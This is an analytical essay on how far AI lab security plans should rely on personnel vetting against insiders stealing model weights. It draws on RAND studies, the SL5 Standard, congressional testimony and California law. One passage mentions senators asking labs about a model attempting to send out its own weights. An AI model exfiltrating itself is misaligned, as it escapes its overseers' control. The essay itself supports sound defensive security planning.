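# How much insider-risk reduction AI lab security plans should credit to personnel vetting

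## Insiders, model weights and what personnel vetting consists of

Personnel vetting is the set of checks an organization uses to decide whether a person may have access to something sensitive, and later whether they may keep it. The checks cover identity, history, ties and conduct. Governments vet the people who handle classified information, and a favorable decision after a government investigation is called a clearance. Companies that build the most capable AI systems also vet their staff, and plans for protecting those systems from theft now rely partly on vetting. How much protection vetting can reasonably be expected to provide depends mostly on what the checks can detect, and when.

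### What there is to steal

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, describes them as massive matrices that sit in data centers and sometimes, at the time of that talk, on researchers' own laptops. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the American research organization RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Training costs have long since passed both figures. A thief who copies the weights avoids that expense but still needs computing power to run the model, which is cheap by comparison. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure its designers fix before training, though RAND notes that a thief might infer it from the weights themselves.

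*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), compares the theft of model weights with the theft of research ideas. Stolen weights can be used at once, while a stolen training method helps only someone with the chips, data and engineers to use it.

The loss is also permanent. A company can reset a stolen password or cancel a stolen badge, but it can't take back weights copied to someone else's machines, and the thief can copy them again. Thiergart adds that whoever holds the weights can remove the safety training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024.

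A mostly honest workforce is less reassuring for an AI lab than for a shop, which can absorb a little pilfering. A lab with 500 trustworthy people and one thief who can read the full weights may lose everything it was guarding in a single theft. However, one person can cause that loss only if the lab's systems let one person copy the weights. Frontier models run to terabytes, which makes copying them slower and easier to notice than copying a memo, and RAND points out that most work with weights doesn't require flexible read access to the whole file.

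On July 21, 2026, the US House Intelligence Committee held an open hearing on the threats of the next 25 years, part of a yearlong review described in its *Crawford Announces Open Full Committee Hearing* (2026). According to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026), Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, told members that China's Ministry of State Security would today be "looking at frontier model companies". H.R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term, described Chinese efforts to embed spies in American firms. Ben Buchanan, the Biden White House's adviser on AI, said that private companies are now among the main counterintelligence targets. Feith's *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, separate testimony to the same committee, named insider compromise as one of three threats around which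 labs and government should organize, along with hacking and the large-scale copying of a model through its outputs.

Former officials of three administrations agree on the target, and their informed opinion is some evidence of motive, but Defense One reports no count of attempts from any of them. A planner can conclude from the hearing that a state may try to use an insider, but would have to estimate separately how often such attempts will succeed.

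### Five kinds of insider

An insider is a person with authorized access who uses it, willingly, under pressure or carelessly, in a way that harms the organization's security. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), uses the word more broadly, for anyone who has or had authorized access, whether or not they cause harm. Its examples include contractors, vendors and repair staff. A plan that vets researchers but not the technician who services the servers leaves out someone with physical access to them.

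For evaluating vetting, the most useful way to sort harmful insiders is by what is already true of them when they are hired.

A planted insider applies for the job on behalf of a sponsor. RAND calls this candidate placement. The tie to the sponsor is what makes the person dangerous, and it exists before the first interview, so there may already be traces of it, such as an invented employer, a borrowed identity or income with no visible source. A capable sponsor will try to leave no traces. It can pick a real engineer with a real degree and a clean record, in which case the only sign is the relationship itself, which both sides are hiding.

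A check at hiring cannot detect recruitment that happens later, when an outsider approaches an employee who joined in good faith and offers money or appeals to loyalty or vanity. Kyzer (2026), in *The next counterintelligence threat may be hiding in federal hiring*, warns that foreign adversaries exploit résumés, recruiting and professional relationships to get at sensitive information, so an approach can look like ordinary career networking. A check at hiring can pick up susceptibility, such as heavy debt or close ties to people whom a foreign government can reach, but plenty of honest applicants have both.

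An employee may well be vulnerable to coercion at hiring, for example because a relative lives under a hostile government or because the employee has a damaging secret. A thorough investigation may find this vulnerability, but the threat that exploits it usually comes later. Sometimes the vulnerability also arises after hiring. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list both seduction and extortion among the methods of human intelligence, and a compromising affair can begin in the employee's third year.

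Disaffected insiders act on a grievance, very often about the job. CISA's examples are missed promotions, bonuses and recognition, and dismissal, none of which can happen before the person starts work. A past employer may remember a bad departure, which is a weak but real warning sign. The end of employment is also a dangerous time, and Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* reports that the agency's September 2026 revision of its guidance added material on separations that go badly. People who steal for their own profit, with no grievance or handler, also fit best in this group because they act on their own account. The best-known AI case is Leon Ding, a former Google engineer. Feith recounts that a jury found Ding guilty in January 2026 of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. Ding had taken over 2,000 pages of confidential material on AI while secretly setting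 up a company in China.

The last type is the careless insider, who means no harm but loses a drive, ignores a security update or opens the wrong attachment. Vetting may turn up past security violations by someone who has held sensitive jobs, but most applicants have no such record, and an honest mistake has no history for vetting to find. *Malicious Insider Threats*, a summary in the University of Nebraska at Omaha's repository, suggests better training and procedures to address mistakes, and better engagement of workers to address negligence.

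Of the five types of insider, only the planted one already has a harmful purpose on the day of hiring. A check can find at most a vulnerability in the recruited and the coerced, and at most a faint pattern of past behavior in the disaffected and the careless. This would matter less if planted insiders made up most of the danger, but nobody has published the mix of types for AI labs. The closest data come from other workplaces. Carnegie Mellon University's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017) covers roughly 1,100 malicious insiders. Outsiders had recruited or induced 157 of them (14.0%), and only 51 (4.6%) showed signs of being disgruntled. The paper also counts 238 who colluded with at least one outsider and 128 who colluded with at least one other insider.

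These counts cover only insiders whose cases came to light, and skilled spies try to avoid detection. A grievance that nobody wrote down would not show up in the 4.6%. The counts also don't separate people planted before hiring from people recruited after it. They still make it hard to defend a plan that builds all its checks around one type of insider.

### The parts of vetting

Vetting programs differ in depth but follow a fairly standard sequence, and company checks usually stop somewhere in the first half.

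1. Identity and employment checks. The employer confirms that applicants are who they claim to be, that they may legally work, and that the degrees and past jobs on the résumé are real. A clumsy plant fails here.
2. Criminal and credit records. A screening firm or government investigator searches court and police records and obtains a credit report. The search finds what someone else has already caught and recorded, and it gets thinner for people who have lived in several countries.
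3. Questionnaire. Applicants account for themselves in writing. The long-standing US form for clearances, Standard Form 86, asks about homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, travel, debts, drug use and arrests, in many cases going back seven or ten years. Lying on it is a federal crime, so a false answer that surfaces later can end a person's access whatever it was hiding.
4. Interviews and references. An investigator questions the applicant, then former supervisors, colleagues and neighbors, including some whom the applicant did not suggest. Companies more often ring two or three referees of the applicant's own choosing.
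5. Adjudication. Someone has to turn the file into a yes or a no. US government adjudicators weigh it against thirteen published guidelines, on subjects such as foreign influence and finances, and consider what might excuse a bad mark. A stricter adjudicator will turn away more future insiders and also more harmless people.
6. Polygraph. An examiner asks questions while instruments record breathing, sweating and blood pressure. Some intelligence agencies require this, and where they do it comes before the final decision. US law bars most private employers from using it on job applicants, and its accuracy is disputed.
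7. Repeat or continuous checks. Governments used to reinvestigate clearance holders every five or ten years. The US government has been replacing that with continuous vetting, in which automated searches look for new arrests, debts and similar events for as long as the person holds the clearance.

The first six of the seven parts on the list cover only the period before a person gets access. Recruitment, most coercion and nearly all workplace grievance happen after that, when only the last part, repeat or continuous checks, is still running. Even these checks are limited, because they can find a new bankruptcy in a database but not a quiet conversation at a conference, which leaves no record.

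Continuous vetting is meant to determine whether a person should have access at all. It is easy to confuse with monitoring, which is recording and reviewing what staff do with their access, such as the files they open and the copies they attempt. A plan has to keep the two separate, because a warning from a server log comes from monitoring, and crediting it to vetting as well would count it twice.

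### Five security levels and their attackers

How good vetting needs to be depends on who is trying to get past it. Most discussion of weight security now uses the scale from RAND's 2024 study. The study defines five classes of attacker by the effort behind a single operation. It also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the attacker class with the same number. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce the definitions unchanged.

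| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources but significant access |
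| SL4 | Leading state institutions, in their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state infrastructure |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND defines the higher security levels more tentatively. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group of about 40 people that wants American labs to have the option of SL5 by about 2028. In May 2025, Thiergart informally guessed that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, but that guess is now a year and a half old.

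RAND's security levels cover insiders only from SL3 up, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. A lab can therefore fully meet SL2 while doing little about its own staff. The insider problem changes at SL4 and SL5, because each class of attacker has the abilities of those below it and the states at the top employ specialists in human intelligence. The SL3 insider is typically a disgruntled employee acting alone, whereas an SL5 insider may be backed by a foreign intelligence service with years to prepare a candidate for the checks listed above and staff who specialize in doing so.

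RAND interviewed 32 of the experts behind the scale and found growing consensus that insiders are a significant source of risk. However, only two of the 32 were insider-threat specialists, and opinions varied widely on how feasible the human-intelligence methods are.

### What credit means

RAND's experts agreed more readily on which measures belong at each level than on which ones contribute most to security. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise decline to rank the measures within a level. That is sensible for a general framework, but it omits the credit given to each measure, which is what a reviewer of a particular lab's plan most needs. Credit is the share of the plan's claimed reduction in insider risk that the plan attributes to one measure.

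In a hypothetical example, two labs each estimate a 5% yearly chance of losing their weights through an insider without any security measures, and each claims that its plan lowers the chance to 1%. Both plans list vetting, tight limits on access, a two-person rule for sensitive actions, and monitoring. But the first lab gives many vetted people broad access and light supervision, so vetting accounts for three of the four percentage points of the reduction, a credit of 75%. The second has built its systems so that hardly anyone can copy the weights alone, and vetting accounts for 0.4 of a point, a credit of 10%.

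If vetting works half as well as both labs assumed, and the measures' contributions simply add up, the first lab's risk rises from 1% to 2.5% a year and the second's from 1% to 1.2%. If vetting achieves nothing, the figures are 4% and 1.4%. Real measures interact, so the actual calculation is more complicated, but the gap between the labs comes from how much each relied on vetting. A reviewer who has only the list of four measures cannot tell which lab wrote it.

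## What existing security plans ask of vetting

None of the four main public plans for securing AI labs estimates how much vetting reduces insider risk, but they specify which staff to check, how deeply, and what else should protect a lab's secrets if a check fails. Those details show roughly how far the planners trust vetting. They rely on it for some protection against ordinary insiders, but mostly plan for the possibility that it will fail against a foreign intelligence service.

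The four plans come largely from one circle of people. Sella Nevo is the first author of RAND's 2024 study of model weights, a co-author of its 2026 study of research ideas, and the sole author of a proposal for a government-backed push toward SL5. The SL5 Task Force took its name and its definition of the top level from the 2024 study. The plans' agreement about vetting is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among four unconnected groups would be.

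### RAND's ratings of bribery, extortion and planted candidates

RAND's 2024 study lists 38 ways to steal weights and puts five of them under human intelligence: bribery and persuasion, extortion, getting a candidate hired, pressure on the organization, and access the organization has approved. Personnel vetting can help with the first three. It does little about pressure on the organization; for example, an attacker might invest in a company and later use the stake to force access.

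RAND asked its experts to rate how feasible each method is for each of the five classes of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The ratings are for an operation against an average technology company with only basic, SL1 security, rather than a lab that vets its staff. The operation succeeds if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain, and the rating is for the most capable attackers in each class. A high rating for bribery would therefore mean that such an attacker could probably bribe someone useful at an ordinary company. The experts did not rate the same attack with and without vetting, so the ratings can't be used to estimate how much harder vetting makes it.

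The ratings also apply to a single attempt, and a state can make many. If each attempt to place a candidate had a 10% chance of success (an invented figure), ten independent attempts would have a 65% chance of at least one success. Vetting that halved the chance per attempt to 5% would lower the ten-attempt chance only to 40%.

RAND used the ratings to sort defenses into security levels. If an attack method scores above 1 for a class of attacker, the defenses against it belong in the lowest level that has to stop that class. A defense's level therefore reflects who might try the attack, not how often the defense stops them.

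RAND describes its published scores as a conceptual "center of mass" of expert opinion, not as true averages. Across all methods, the experts agreed less about state attackers than about weaker ones, so the scores are least settled for the attackers that might lead a lab to seek government clearances for its staff.

The historical cases of bribery and persuasion in the study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include Ana Montes, who spied out of political conviction, and Robert Hanssen, who did it for money. Montes worked for the US Defense Intelligence Agency and Hanssen for the FBI, so both had passed government investigations. Their cases show that a clearance doesn't prove loyalty, but two cases can't show how often clearances fail, since nobody hears about the spies whom investigators turned away.

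RAND's main recommendations include setting up insider-threat programs, reducing the number of people authorized to access the weights, and hardening the interfaces through which staff use them. A lab that adopted only an insider-threat program would be following a small part of the plan.

### Screening at level 3, clearances at level 5

RAND's 2026 study is more specific about where vetting applies. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 with 20 experts, ten attending in person and ten contributing separately, and conducted eight 45-minute interviews. Only three participants specialized in human-intelligence attacks, but the group consistently treated such attacks as the highest-priority threat. Participants rated them highly feasible for all five classes of attacker, even amateurs. The rating for amateurs is less surprising given that the category includes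 a researcher talking too freely at a conference.

The study's five levels are for protecting research ideas, and the study assumes that the lab has already secured its weights to an appropriate level. The personnel measures build up as follows.

At level 1, staff sign nondisclosure agreements that cover research ideas. Level 2 adds security training, exit procedures for people who leave, and protection for whistleblowers. Level 3 adds insiders to the list of attackers and is the first level to require background screening. Commercial or government services check people in relevant roles, such as security staff and researchers on the most sensitive projects. The level 3 requirements do not specify which records screeners should search or which findings should bar a candidate, so one lab could meet them with a quick criminal-records search and another with months of interviews. A reviewer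 who reads "new-hire screening" in a plan needs to ask what the screening involves.

The same level adds random spot checks, limits on copying, and software that flags departures from each user's normal behavior. These measures target people who have already passed the screening.

Level 4 has to withstand ordinary operations by leading states, but it adds no deeper background investigation. Instead, staff with the most sensitive access must disclose relationships that could create a conflict of interest or expose them to coercion. They also need approval for foreign travel and must take vacations, during which a colleague covering their job may notice something wrong. The disclosures count as vetting because they bear on whether a person should keep access, but they rely on self-reporting, so an employee who has been recruited can hide it by leaving out one relationship.

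Against planted operatives, level 4 relies mainly on compartmentalization, dividing the research so that each person can reach only part of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this the "primary structural defense" against sophisticated insiders. They accept that a state may get someone hired, and use separate encryption keys to confine that person to one body of research. Access to the most sensitive material also requires more than one person.

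Clearances appear only at level 5, where certain research is open only to people who are cleared under a single national system or have passed an equivalent check. The plan calls this a "more direct (though still imperfect)" defense against planted operatives, because an investigation may keep an operative out altogether, while a compartment only limits what the operative can take. But it doesn't estimate how many operatives an investigation would catch. Level 5 also bans remote work on the protected research, restricts travel, bars staff in the top compartments from working in any other, and may require people to live on site. Because all these measures apply together, even an excellent security record at a level 5 lab would not by itself show how much the clearances had contributed.

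Vetting probably deserves more credit in a plan for protecting ideas than in one for protecting weights. A researcher can explain a training method over the phone in half an hour, and server security can't prevent that. A lab can block or slow the copying of weights even when it has misjudged the person copying them, so protecting weights depends less on vetting.

### The SL5 Standard and its five tiers

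The most detailed vetting scheme designed for AI labs is in version 0.1 of the SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). This first version covers only requirements that take years to prepare, written as additions to the security controls that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes for federal systems. The Task Force wants labs to be able to implement SL5 within six months of deciding to. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology expects labs to automate AI research before they reach SL5, unless they change course.

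Under the standard, a lab assigns every position to one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for basic corporate access to SenL-5 for custodians, the few people who operate directly on the weights. The lab also assigns a level to external developers. Checks and obligations increase with the level.

| Tier | Checks | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Disclosure form and baseline checks; SenL-1 rescreened every 18 months | Nondisclosure agreement; acknowledgment of monitoring |
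| SenL-3 | Disclosure form; deeper vetting than the tiers below | Also reporting of foreign contacts and limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Also verified interviews with the person and with references | Also notice of travel and acknowledgment of the two-person rule |
| SenL-5 | As for SenL-4, with rescreening every 13 months | Also special rules for custodians and restrictions after leaving |

The disclosure form is a "Private SF-86", modeled on the US government's clearance questionnaire, but its answers are checked only against sources a private company can lawfully use. The standard also calls approval at the top tier a "SenL-5 clearance". No government investigates the person or makes the decision, so a plan that refers to "cleared staff" may mean people approved only by their employer.

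Rescreening every 13 to 18 months is much more frequent than the old government schedule of every five or ten years, but a person can still change between screenings. If an adversary recruits someone at a random moment, the next scheduled screening is on average nine months away at SenL-1 and six and a half months away at SenL-5. A promotion to a higher tier or a warning from monitoring would bring it forward.

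The standard's headings also make double counting easy. Its monitoring for the lowest two tiers includes periodic criminal-records checks, which are a form of vetting. The tiers also combine vetting with access limits. Giving fewer people SenL-5 access would reduce risk even if the interviews for that tier caught nobody.

Vetting still matters a great deal in this scheme because the tier determines how the other controls apply. Only SenL-5 staff may enter the protected areas without an escort, and two authorized people must be present at all times. SenL-4 employees and outside vendors need a SenL-5 escort, and the lab logs what they do. Any two-person approval of an operation on the weights must include at least one SenL-5 custodian. If the interviews let the wrong person into SenL-5, that person can escort others and act as one of the two approvers.

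Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, calling two-person control "particularly important given the limitations of private-sector vetting against sophisticated adversaries." Their first open question is whether private vetting is good enough for SL5 or whether labs will need government help through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers. They also leave open how to screen people who are not US citizens to an equivalent standard, and whether California and Illinois law permits the monitoring they want.

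The standard's limit on how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights depends even less on trust. It is meant to prevent theft even if other measures, which would include vetting, fail. The standard therefore treats its vetting scheme as the best that private companies can do, but the rest of the design assumes that vetting may not be enough.

Security chiefs and staff from Anthropic and OpenAI are among the contributors the standard acknowledges. The standard also states that being listed does not imply endorsement, so neither company's participation shows that it vets staff this way.

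### A government-backed sprint

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay for the Institute for Progress think tank, Nevo proposes that the US government develop the missing tools over two to three years. CISA would work with the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which conducts most US clearance investigations, to develop screening for AI staff with sensitive access. The screening would have to balance security against hiring speed. Nevo thinks it may need exceptions to employment law, and cites US Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules as a precedent.

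Nevo pairs this screening with controls on the people who pass it. He wants every interface to the weights, including those insiders use, hardened so that no one person can copy or alter the weights. Limiting data transfer rates and cutting networks off from the outside would help. Nevo also wants protocols for threatened staff to contact the government, which would help a coerced employee whom screening might only turn away.

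It also calls for faster clearances for key people in industry, but here the aim is to let the government share classified warnings with them. A lab might learn from such a warning that a particular intelligence service is trying to recruit its engineers, which could be very useful. That benefit would come from having some cleared staff, so a plan should not count it as proof that clearance investigations catch spies.

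Nevo proposes testing the defenses four times a year. Teams from US intelligence and military cyber agencies would attack important AI systems, sometimes with an insider's credentials, to see what a rogue employee could do. The tests with insider credentials could show a reviewer how often the technical controls stop an insider when vetting has failed. Nobody has proposed an equivalent test for the vetting. After a few years of such tests, the lab would know much more about its access controls than about its background checks, which alone is a reason for caution about any plan that gives vetting most of the credit.

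### Which insiders the developers plan for

AI companies publish their own frameworks that set out the safeguards a model needs as it becomes more capable. A reviewer has to know which people a company's security target covers before asking how well the company vets people.

Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 security standard, meant for models that could help someone build biological or chemical weapons, in May 2025. The standard covered most attackers, including ordinary employees. Shortly before, Anthropic had revised its Responsible Scaling Policy to exclude "sophisticated" insiders, a group that included people who had standing access to systems that process the weights or could request it. The revised policy also excluded employees working for a state.

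That exclusion leaves out much of the risk that vetting is supposed to reduce. A company of 1,000 people might have 50 who can reach the systems that process the weights. Under a target like the 2025 one, the company could meet its standard by making theft hard for the other 950. Even if it also vetted the 50 carefully, meeting the standard would not be evidence that the vetting worked. Still, stating the exclusion openly is better than claiming protection the company doesn't have.

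In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that version of the policy. The new one separates what the company will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it relies more on regular public risk reports. A reviewer should treat the 2025 wording as evidence of what Anthropic thought achievable at the time, not as its current threat model.

Nevo's essay criticizes the other two large developers on the basis of frameworks from 2025. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets SL2 as the target for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. On RAND's scale, SL2 is not meant to stop insiders. The framework recommends SL3 and SL4, which do cover insiders, for models that could greatly speed up or automate AI research. Whether DeepMind's security target covers threats from its own employees therefore depends on which dangerous capability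 a model has.

Nevo finds less to assess at OpenAI. Nevo reads version 2 of its Preparedness Framework as committing the company to no concrete security measures, benchmarks or processes, even for models that make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. If that reading is right, the framework gives an outsider no basis for crediting vetting or any other security measure. OpenAI may still vet its personnel, since companies have good reasons to keep some of their security private.

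### The senators' questions

On April 29, 2026, US senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. They asked for the missing information in writing by May 26. The text appears in *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026), from the Office of Senator Jim Banks.

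The senators ask nine questions, starting with how each company vets people, detects insider threats and monitors staff with privileged access. They also ask how many people have direct or indirect privileged access to weights, how that number has changed, and whether the company believes it can protect its weights from Chinese attackers. They ask how many Chinese nationals each company employs, how many of them have privileged access, and which roles, if any, are closed to them. Two questions are about notifying the government, one of theft by people and the other of a model's attempt to send out its own weights, which no background check could prevent.

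The most useful of these for judging a security plan may be the headcount. A lab with 2,000 people who can reach the weights needs far more from its vetting than a lab with 20. If each person had a one-in-10,000 chance of becoming a harmful insider in a given year (again an invented figure), the first lab would have about an 18% chance of at least one, and the second about 0.2%. Vetting at the first lab would have to cut the risk per person by about 99% to bring its total risk down to the second lab's level.

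The questions about nationality reflect a concern, for which the letter cites an April 2025 report, that people with family or financial ties to mainland China are particularly exposed to pressure from its government. That exposure is a reason to ask about ties and to offer people protection from threats. But counting Chinese nationals measures the danger poorly, because the count includes many people with no harmful intent and omits people of other nationalities whom China has recruited.

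None of the nine questions asks how many candidates a company has rejected through vetting, or how many people passed vetting and later caused trouble. Full answers would describe what the companies do without showing how well it works.

### Central defense or supplement

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* gives vetting a much more prominent place than the RAND studies do. It starts from US export controls, which can apply when a foreign employee gains access to controlled technology inside the United States, and it opposes both ignoring the problem and barring foreign researchers. Companies in other industries have long used technology control plans, which set out what each foreign employee may access, and the article calls vetting "a key element" of such plans for AI labs. Without credible vetting, a lab might have to exclude people it could safely have hired, so on this view a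 plan that measured vetting only by how much it reduces theft would undervalue it.

ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site for people with clearances, goes further. In its account of US intelligence legislation on AI, vetting and adjudication become "even more central", and cleared engineers act as gatekeepers for the most sensitive systems. The site has a commercial interest in clearances, but labs still need people to run the servers, approve exceptions and repair machines, and software can't replace all of them.

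Vetting can also strengthen the other controls. Suppose one custodian in 50 secretly works for someone else. If a lab picks pairs at random from a large pool, both members will be compromised about once in 2,500 pairings. Vetting that halves the share of compromised custodians cuts this to once in 10,000, so it removes half the risk from individuals and three-quarters of the risk from pairs. However, a state that places two people would try to get them paired, and then the chances are no longer independent.

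The same numbers also support treating vetting as a supplement, because it has less risk to remove when technical controls are better. Without a two-person rule, halving the share of bad custodians reduces risk by one percentage point, from 2% to 1%. With the rule, it reduces risk by only 0.03 of a point, from 0.04% to 0.01%.

The two camps are partly answering different questions. Vetting is central because it comes first and determines who gets access. The plans written for the most capable attackers also limit what a person with access can do alone, on the assumption that some vetting decisions will be wrong. Any of these plans can support a lab's decision to vet its staff, but none justifies crediting vetting with most of the lab's reduction in insider risk, least of all at SL5, where the plans express the most doubt about vetting.

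| Plan | Vetting and related measures | Level | Main measures beside it | Stated size of vetting's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND (2024) | Insider-threat programs; bribery, extortion and planted candidates treated as routes to the weights | Insiders in scope from SL3 | Fewer people with access; hardened interfaces | None |
| Brass-Gershovich and colleagues (2026) | Background screening for relevant roles, later cleared staff or an equivalent | Screening at 3, clearances at 5 | Spot checks and behavior monitoring from 3; separately encrypted compartments and multi-person access from 4 | None; clearances "still imperfect" |
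| Thiergart and colleagues (2026) | Disclosure form for all staff; verified interviews at SenL-4 and SenL-5; rescreening every 18 to 13 months | SL5 | Two-person control, escorts, monitoring, limits on outgoing data | None; whether private vetting suffices is an open question |
| Nevo | Screening that US agencies would develop | SL5 | Hardened interfaces, transfer limits, attack tests with insider credentials | None |

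## Choosing between company background checks and government clearances

A lab can check its own staff, ask the government to investigate them, or do both. The government knows far more than any company about foreign intelligence services, but a company can check everyone it employs, including researchers who can't hold a US clearance because they aren't US citizens. The law limits both kinds of check, and neither is better against every kind of insider.

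### What each side can ask and search

Besides the usual checks of employment, references and court records, a company can read an applicant's papers, patents and company filings. Federal law requires an employer to get the applicant's written permission before buying a background report, and restricts hiring decisions based on national origin or citizenship. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), notes that California employers also may not ask about criminal history on an initial job application.

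The gaps are largest for foreign ties. In *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026), Tom Lyons argues that a technology company has no way to know whether a new employee draws a second salary from a program linked to the Chinese military. Lyons spent a career at the CIA and co-founded the 2430 Group, which helps companies defend against economic espionage. "No way" is probably too strong, because by his own account Leon Ding, the Google engineer convicted in January, openly pitched the stolen chip designs to investors in China. A company that searched Chinese-language sources might find a case like that, but only after the employee had started work.

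A government investigator can start from the same questionnaire and court records that a company uses, then check the answers against files that companies aren't allowed to see, including intelligence agencies' records, other departments' earlier investigations, and visa and border records. Suppose an applicant lists three years at a small consultancy in Singapore. The hiring company calls the number on the résumé and gets a warm reference. An intelligence agency may already know that the consultancy is a front. If it doesn't, the government is in much the same position as the hiring company.

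The penalties for lying also differ. Knowingly lying about a material fact on the SF-86, the government's clearance form, can bring up to five years in prison. The SL5 Standard's private version of the form has similar questions, but a false answer to a private employer is not in itself the same crime. The company can withdraw the offer or dismiss the person, and perhaps sue.

Harvard chemist Charles Lieber drew $50,000 a month from a Chinese university with military ties, according to Lyons, who notes that taking such money is not a crime unless prosecutors can prove the theft of a specific trade secret. In 2021 a jury convicted Lieber of tax offenses and of making false statements to federal authorities about the arrangement. Prosecutors could not have brought the false-statement charges if he had lied only to a private employer. But a planted spy already risks a longer sentence for espionage,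 and so has little reason to answer truthfully on either a company form or a government one.

### California's disclosure rules

Most frontier labs have their headquarters in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) governs many background checks. According to Just Security, an employer that commissions a third party's investigative report on someone must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry in writing, obtain written authorization, and give the person the right to request a copy.

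These rules do little harm to security when applied to a search of criminal records, and they help people correct mistakes. But if a report covers possible ties to a foreign intelligence service, a planted applicant who requests a copy learns which contacts the investigator found and which ones the investigator missed. The sponsor can then prepare its next candidate better. Lyons testified that ICRAA in effect prevents companies from making such assessments. He asked Congress to override the act so that technology companies can check employees for foreign ownership, control or influence, a test that the government normally applies to whole companies.

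However, ICRAA allows a foreign-influence check, though it makes a secret one difficult. A lab can ask about foreign employers, funding and talent programs (state schemes that recruit researchers from abroad) and compare the answers with published papers and company registers, if it accepts that the applicant may see the result. It can't safely include confidential sources in the report. Lyons's objection is therefore strongest for the few most sensitive jobs, where a state might sponsor an applicant, and weaker for ordinary conflicts of interest that applicants leave off a form.

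Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and once sat on OpenAI's board, was more cautious at the same hearing. She said state employment law may discourage intensive vetting and monitoring, and that more legal clarity would help (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). Neither witness gave an example of a lab that had dropped a check because of ICRAA, so it's hard to tell how much the act weakens security in practice.

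A reviewer can find out how much disclosure duties limit a particular lab's vetting. If the lab credits its vetting with finding hidden foreign ties, it should be able to explain who does the research, whether the applicant can obtain the report, and what investigators leave out because the applicant might read it. The lab should also get legal advice before assuming that moving the research in-house avoids those duties.

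### Staff who cannot hold a clearance

A US clearance normally goes to a citizen whose work for the government requires access to classified information. Most lab staff don't do such work. Mitch and colleagues suggest that the government could extend clearances to lab employees without a federal contract if it considers their work of national interest, but the citizenship rule would still apply.

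According to Just Security, CSET found that about 70% of leading AI researchers based in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. That figure overstates the share who can't hold a clearance, because it includes naturalized citizens and Americans who studied abroad. Senator Martin Heinrich said that international students earn 60% of computer science doctorates in *Research Security Risks Posed by Foreign Nationals from Countries of Risk* (2025), the record of a Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources hearing on the Energy Department's laboratories. A planner needs to know how many of the people who can reach a given lab's weights are citizens, which neither figure measures.

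Suppose 40 people can reach a lab's weights and 15 of them are not citizens. If everyone poses the same risk and a clearance halves it, clearing the 25 citizens reduces the lab's insider risk by about 31%, not the 50% that a reader of the plan might assume. If the lab also removes the 15 noncitizens' access, the reduction is about 69%. But removing any 15 people's access would account for 37.5 percentage points of that, so the plan should credit those points to access minimization rather than vetting. The lab may also lose researchers it can't replace.

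### Screening for contacts instead of nationality

Export-control practice offers a way to vet people whom the clearance system leaves out. When a company in the United States releases controlled technology to a foreign employee, the law treats the release as an export to that person's country of nationality. Companies manage these releases with technology control plans. Personnel screening is only one of six elements the Commerce Department looks for in these plans, along with management commitment, physical security, information security, training and self-evaluation.

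The US rules on military technology include a model for screening employees. Under one provision, nationality alone does not prohibit access. For certain transfers, an organization can either rely on a clearance from the host government or screen its employees for "substantive contacts" with particular countries. According to Just Security, an employee has such contacts if they often visit one of the countries, stay in touch with its citizens or with people who act for it, or still do business or have money there. Other behavior that suggests the person might pass technology on also counts.

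This suits an AI lab better than screening by citizenship. It would apply to an American with a hidden consulting contract in Shenzhen and clear a Chinese-born researcher who left 20 years ago and has no remaining ties. But a rule about staying in touch with a country's citizens also covers anyone who phones their parents in China every Sunday. An adjudicator has to judge which contacts matter, and often knows of them only because the employee disclosed them.

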